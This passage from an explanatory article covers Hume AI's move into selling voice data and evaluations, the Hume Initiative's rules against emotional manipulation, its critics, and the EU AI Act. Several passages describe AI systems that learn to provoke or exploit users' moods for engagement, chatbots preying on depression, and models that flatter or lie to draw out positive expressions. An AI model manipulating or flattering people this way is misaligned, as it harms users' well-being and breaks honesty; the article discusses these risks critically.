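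The Hume AI deal was smaller, and the company said it would keep training its own models. A regulator would ask whether Hume AI could still compete with Google in voice after losing its chief scientist and several senior engineers. That is harder to answer because the company's new strategy is to seek customers like Google.

### Selling to other laboratories

In the January announcement, three weeks into the year, Ettinger said Hume AI was on track for more than $100 million of revenue in 2026, not counting the Google agreement. That forecast exceeded the total raised in the company's announced funding rounds. HIT Consultant's *Hume AI Taps Appen Veteran Andrew Ettinger as CEO* (2026) describes the company as changing from a startup focused on models to a supplier of research infrastructure. The expected revenue was to come from AI laboratories buying data, annotations and evaluations.

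The company justifies the change by arguing that data now limits voice models more than design does. Baum writes in *Building Voice Models Is No Longer a Modeling Problem* that research teams spend roughly 80% of their effort assembling datasets and the systems for training and testing on them. Hume AI had already built such systems for itself. It now sells recordings tagged with more than 200 emotions and 400 qualities of voice, and it offers human ratings of hundreds of thousands of clips in as little as four hours. Its "voice gym" supplies test prompts from settings such as customer service and medicine. People judge the spoken answers from a laboratory's model, and the laboratory uses their preferences as the reward for further training. In effect, the company now sells Cowen's survey methods. It did not stop developing models altogether, and in March 2026 it released TADA, which generates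 speech faster by matching text and sound one to one.

In July 2026, Hume AI published a benchmark of more than 40 voice models, described in *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* and based on over a million human ratings. No text-to-speech system placed in the top five on all eight groups of abilities. More tellingly, some models that take in speech and reply to it received the sound of a voice but still responded mainly to the words. When a bank's software asks whether a customer recognizes a suspicious payment, a firm "yes" and a hesitant one mean different things, and many models missed the difference. Taking in audio directly, as EVI 2 did, therefore doesn't guarantee that a model uses the sound of the voice.

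Hume AI also compared automated judges with trained human raters. The two agreed most on questions with a checkable answer, such as whether the model had pronounced a word correctly, and least on open-ended ones, such as whether a voice suited an acting role. The finding is plausible, and it suits Hume AI, which sells human ratings. The company's rankings involve a similar conflict of interest, because Google licenses its technology and it says that five of the seven leading AI laboratories, which it does not name, trust it. Hume AI's *Introducing the first audio-native decision model* lists five conversational models, with a Google model first at 3.76 and an OpenAI model second at 3.74, a gap that would mean little even if the judge were disinterested.

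By autumn 2026 the company had returned to measurement. In October it introduced new tools for scoring expression, and in November a model that answers questions about a recording, such as which emotion a customer is showing or whether the reply addressed what the caller asked. For the expression tools, the company reports the highest overall AUC of 11 systems on 32 public speech datasets. AUC is the chance that a system scores a random clip with a given quality higher than a random clip without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suggested uses include robots, market research and job interviews, where the software would pick out moments in a candidate's answers for closer review. Interviews depend on reading one person at a time, and Cowen's webcam results were weakest at this.

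## The Hume Initiative: rules against emotional manipulation

Software that could read a person's emotions accurately would also be good at detecting when that person is easy to persuade. Cowen has warned of this danger since Hume AI's early days, and he set up a nonprofit, the Hume Initiative, to write rules against using the technology to manipulate people.

### Cowen's case against engagement

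Cowen argues that an algorithm can learn to exploit people's emotions without anyone meaning harm. Suppose a social media company rewards an algorithm for keeping people in its app. The algorithm tries different posts on millions of users and learns what works on whom. If people in a bad mood stay longer when provoked, it will learn to provoke them, even though no engineer designed it to. On the podcast Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots in April 2022, Cowen gave the example of someone whose late food order has just been cancelled and is therefore easy to draw into an infuriating comment thread.

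Cowen thought engagement could be a reasonable proxy for well-being, since people often spend time on things they enjoy. But it counts time spent angry the same as time spent happy. In the 2022 essay *Can AI Teach Itself to Improve Our Well-Being?*, he proposed a feed that would treat anger as a sign that something had gone wrong. He also argued that neural networks already pick up emotional cues from their data, in ways that people can barely inspect or control. If he is right, refusing to measure emotion openly would not keep it out of algorithms.

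In *The Ex-Google Scientist Racing to Make AI Care About Human Well-being*, an interview from around the time of GPT-4, Cowen warned that a chatbot funded by advertising might hold people's attention by preying on "their self-esteem issues or their depression". He wanted AI to put human well-being first and drop any objective that conflicts with it. Such an AI would have to determine what is good for people, and it might overrule a user who would rather hear bad news.

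His proposed remedy changed over time. In 2022 he suggested that a digital assistant could treat a user's frustration as evidence of a bad answer and update its network accordingly. In Every's *He Built an AI Model That Can Decode Your Emotions*, from April 2024, he said Hume AI's software was trying to work out "What bits can I flip to make you happier?" But in a later interview, summarized in TWiT's *The Ethics of AI That Reads Your Emotions*, he warned that systems trained on momentary signs of satisfaction can end up flattering people instead of helping them. He now stressed long-term happiness, health and social connection. This is a better target, but progress toward it takes much longer to measure. Software can score a voice in a second but needs months of data to show whether someone has more friends. He made all these statements before he joined Google.

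### The nonprofit and its committee

Cowen conceived the Initiative alongside the company and was its executive director while running Hume AI. In 2022, Hume AI was the Initiative's only financial supporter. Biometric Update's *Lots of skepticism and worry about emotion recognition* reported in January 2022 that some recognizable names in ethical AI were associated with the project, even though it was impossible to say whether software could read feelings accurately and ethically.

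The Hume Initiative's *An initiative to steer the future of AI* lists 11 committee members, including Cowen and Keltner. Desmond Ong studies how computers model emotion, and Taniya Mishra had directed AI research at Affectiva, an emotion-recognition company. Ben Bland chaired a working group on empathic AI at the engineering body IEEE. Other members came from law, the US Census Bureau and Google's Empathy Lab.

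Cowen thought most efforts in AI ethics stopped at broad principles. If those became law, a judge with no training in AI or emotion science would have to decide what they allowed. So the committee also judged specific applications. It supported some in fields such as health, digital assistants, photography and animation, provided they met stated conditions. It permanently ruled out others, which Cowen said included mass surveillance. Developers with an idea on neither list were to get in touch.

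The Hume Initiative's *Ethical Guidelines for Empathic AI* apply to technology "explicitly designed to respond to cues of emotion". They therefore don't cover a recommendation algorithm that learns to exploit bad moods without anyone designing it to, even though Cowen's argument starts from that case.

### One companion app, two goals

An invented example shows what the rules would require. A user tells a companion app that she has to leave to meet a friend. The app can answer in a wounded voice that it will miss her, or it can wish her a good evening. Users who hear the wounded reply stay for 45 minutes on average and rate their well-being a week later at 5.9 out of 10. Those who hear the friendly goodbye stay for 25 minutes and give a rating of 6.3. Training the app for longer sessions makes the wounded reply more common, but training it for higher reported well-being makes that reply rarer.

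The six principles in the Hume Initiative's *Guiding Principles* would apply to the two versions roughly as follows.

| Principle | Tuned for session length | Tuned for reported well-being | What the developer would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence: benefits must substantially outweigh costs | Fails if users end up worse off, however long they stay | Passes only if the gain is substantial | Well-being with and without the app |
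| Emotional primacy: emotion is not a means to an end | Fails, because sympathy becomes a way to add minutes | Passes if well-being guides which emotions the app encourages | The app's effect on users' emotions |
| Scientific legitimacy: evidence must support claims | Cannot cite long sessions as proof that it relieves loneliness | Can make that claim if studies support it | Loneliness, in repeated studies |
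| Inclusivity: no group bears extra costs | Fails if it harms some groups more | Faces the same test | Results by culture, demographic group and neurodiversity |
| Transparency: people can make informed decisions | Must explain that it uses their moods to keep them talking | Must explain how it tracks their well-being | Whether users understand the explanation |
| Consent: people agree and can withdraw | Needs a consent that few informed users would give | Needs consent again as the effects become clear | How many still agree after hearing the risks |

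How much a developer has to measure depends on the number of users, the riskiness of the field and the time people spend. The Hume Initiative's *Measuring Well-being* ranks measures in three tiers. The first tier covers day-to-day signs, such as reported emotions and tone of voice, and the second covers slower ones, such as satisfaction with life. It places user satisfaction only in the third tier, noting that smokers may be satisfied with tobacco.

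If companionship counted as a low-risk field, which is a lenient assumption, and people used the app for 25 minutes a day, the developer would have to track two measures in at least 200 randomly chosen users every week. If longer sessions pushed average use past an hour a day, the app would become high-risk. The developer would then have to track four measures, two of them from the first tier, in 1,000 users every day and publish anonymized results.

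The Initiative also asks for randomized tests before release. Heavy users of a companion app may have been lonelier to begin with, so comparing them with light users would not show how the app affected them. Randomly assigning users to one of two versions avoids this problem.

Some of the required samples are too small to be useful. A low-risk app with a few hundred users needs to follow only 20 of them. If ratings typically vary by about two points from person to person, the average from 20 people has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, more than twice the difference between the two replies in the example. With 1,000 people, the margin falls to 0.12 points.

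Averages can also hide harm to the people Cowen worries about most. Suppose the app raises well-being by 0.5 points for 90% of users and lowers it by 3 points for the 10% who are depressed. The average still rises by 0.15 points. Inclusivity requires separate results for demographic, cultural and neurodiverse groups, but a developer could meet that requirement without looking separately at users who are depressed or lonely.

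### From guidelines to terms of service

The Initiative had no power to enforce its guidelines, so Hume AI bound its customers to them by contract. Cowen said in 2022 that the company's terms of use required every customer to follow the guidelines, and that developers with unsupported uses could not get access. In 2023 the company told Axios that customers could not use its technology for surveillance or manipulation, or to trick people into thinking they were talking to a human. In September 2025, Hume AI's *Use case guidelines* for developers still required all commercial applications to follow the Initiative's rules.

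Checking compliance is harder than requiring it. The blog post *I'm hopeful but wary of "empathic" AI* (2024) reports that a Hume AI product manager told the blogger the company vetted every app built on its software. The blogger asked how that could continue as the number of users grew. A small team can screen application forms, but nobody can tell from a form what an app's algorithm is rewarded for.

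Hume AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), still online in November 2026, is much closer to an ordinary software company's rules. It forbids exploiting minors, encouraging self-harm, copying voices without consent and deploying surveillance tools. Customers must disclose when people are dealing with an AI agent. But the policy does not mention the Initiative, and it has no rule against using people's emotions to increase purchases or engagement. The heading "Manipulate or Abuse Service" covers things like fake accounts and misused credits. Under this policy alone, the companion app could use its wounded voice as long as it disclosed that it was an AI.

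The sections on licensing and prohibited conduct in Hume AI's *Terms of Service* (2026) do not mention the Initiative either. They ban illegal use and conduct that risks harming others, which might cover the worst cases of manipulation. They also forbid customers to publish benchmarks or performance information about the service. This fits poorly with the Initiative's principle of scientific legitimacy, which calls for rigorous scrutiny of what emotional software can do. A customer who found that Hume AI's scores were unreliable for some group would risk breaking the contract by publishing the result.

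### What critics object to

The initiative's most obvious weakness is its conflict of interest. Cowen ran the company, directed the nonprofit and sat on the committee that decided which products were acceptable. Keltner, the company's chief scientific adviser, was also on the committee. Cowen answered that ethical commitments are good for business because customers prefer a company that has publicly bound itself. There is some evidence for this, since Union Square Ventures cited Hume AI's list of uses it would never support when explaining its investment. But a company that adopts rules for commercial reasons may drop them when they become unprofitable, and the blogger worried that pressure from investors would lead Hume AI to loosen its safeguards.

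McStay and Bakir, who study emotional AI, raise the related question of whose interests an empathetic system serves. They list addiction, deception and psychological dependency among its risks, and urge developers to remember how market pressure shaped social media. McStay chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7014.1, a set of recommendations for AI companions and assistants that emulate empathy. According to the Emotional AI Lab, about 70 people from many countries worked on it for 18 months and agreed on 29 recommendations. The recommendations are voluntary, like the Initiative's guidelines, but no single company controls them.

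Well-being is also hard to measure. Hume AI said it had trained EVI to optimize for positive expressions, but the blogger objected that these are not the same as good outcomes, since a language model might lie or manipulate people to elicit such expressions. The Initiative's own guidelines support this criticism. They acknowledge that no measure is perfect and tell developers to combine several. They also count accurate beliefs as one sign of well-being, which would penalize comforting falsehoods, and warn against training AI to remove unpleasant emotions, since people choose to watch horror movies. Cowen later warned about flattery, which brought him close to the blogger's position.

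The blogger also found a smaller gap between principle and practice. The inclusivity principle makes developers responsible for treating neurodiverse people fairly, but the product manager said the company's research had not explicitly measured neurodiversity. He expected representative samples to include neurodiverse people. However, a few autistic participants in a large sample would not show whether the software misreads autistic voices, because their results would barely affect the average.

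The philosopher Alba Curry objects to the whole enterprise, arguing in the University of Leeds' *Conversational AI's empathetic responses are 'deeply morally problematic', AHC philosopher argues* that regulating people's emotions has no place in conversational AI. The blogger hoped that emotion-reading tools could help people who miss social cues, but still feared that another company would build similar models without Hume AI's rules. Cowen's best reply is his 2022 point that algorithms already respond to emotion and that measuring it explicitly at least makes this visible. That is a good reason to study what a social media feed does to its users, but a weaker reason to sell a persuasive voice, which gives developers a new way to influence people as well as observe them.

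### What European law requires

By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI that infers emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025. In other settings such systems are legal, but those who use them must tell people that they are in use. The Act also classes them as high-risk and requires testing and oversight from December 2027.

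| | The Hume Initiative's principles | Hume AI's 2025 policy | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using emotional cues to raise engagement | Ruled out | Not mentioned | Banned if manipulative techniques distort behavior and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm |
| Reading emotions at work or school | No general ban | Not mentioned | Banned, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Emotion inferred from text alone | Covered | Not mentioned | Outside the rules on emotion recognition |
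| Worst penalty | None of its own | Loss of the account and a report to the authorities | A fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The Initiative's rule on engagement is stricter than European law because it doesn't require proof of significant harm. The companion app would break the rule as soon as its developer used emotional cues to lengthen sessions. A regulator in Europe would have to show that the app's wounded voice distorted users' decisions and was likely to cause them significant harm.

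TWiT describes the European rules as a ban on attaching emotion labels to faces and voices, which is broader than the actual ban. Cowen argued in the same interview that blanket bans might backfire by stopping researchers from finding out whether AI helps or harms people. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so his objection does not apply to a university study. It is stronger for products already in use. Under the European Commission's guidance, employers cannot use the medical exception to monitor general stress, so a company could ask its employees whether a new AI assistant was causing them stress but could not score their voices to find out.

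The guidance also extends the workplace ban to job applicants, which matters for the interview tools Hume AI suggested in 2026. The company tells developers not to treat its scores as direct readings of what someone feels, and the Act distinguishes noticing a smile from inferring happiness. But an employer who judged a candidate by a score labelled "anxiety" would find it hard to rely on that distinction.

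### Whether the rules still bind anyone

The Initiative appears to be dormant. It promised to expand its lists as new applications arose, but in February 2026 its website still listed Cowen as chief executive of Hume AI, a month after he had left. It also listed Ong at the National University of Singapore, while the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* places him at the University of Texas at Austin. Hume AI's own website offers stronger evidence than these outdated details, which do not prove that the nonprofit has closed. An older version of the company's site listed the principles and said that the Initiative's guidelines informed "all of our work". Its *About* page in November 2026 mentions neither the principles nor the guidelines.

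No public document binds Google to the principles. Neither Cowen's membership of the committee nor that of the founder of Google's Empathy Lab commits Google, Cowen's new employer. The licensing agreement of January 2026 could contain ethical conditions, but the companies have not published it. Hume AI's standard terms no longer include the guidelines, and a separately signed order would override those terms wherever the two conflict. The AI Act does bind Google in Europe, where Gemini is not allowed to infer employees' emotions from their voices at work. Unless a regulator can show significant harm, Google's own policies mostly determine whether Gemini may use a customer's mood to keep a conversation going.
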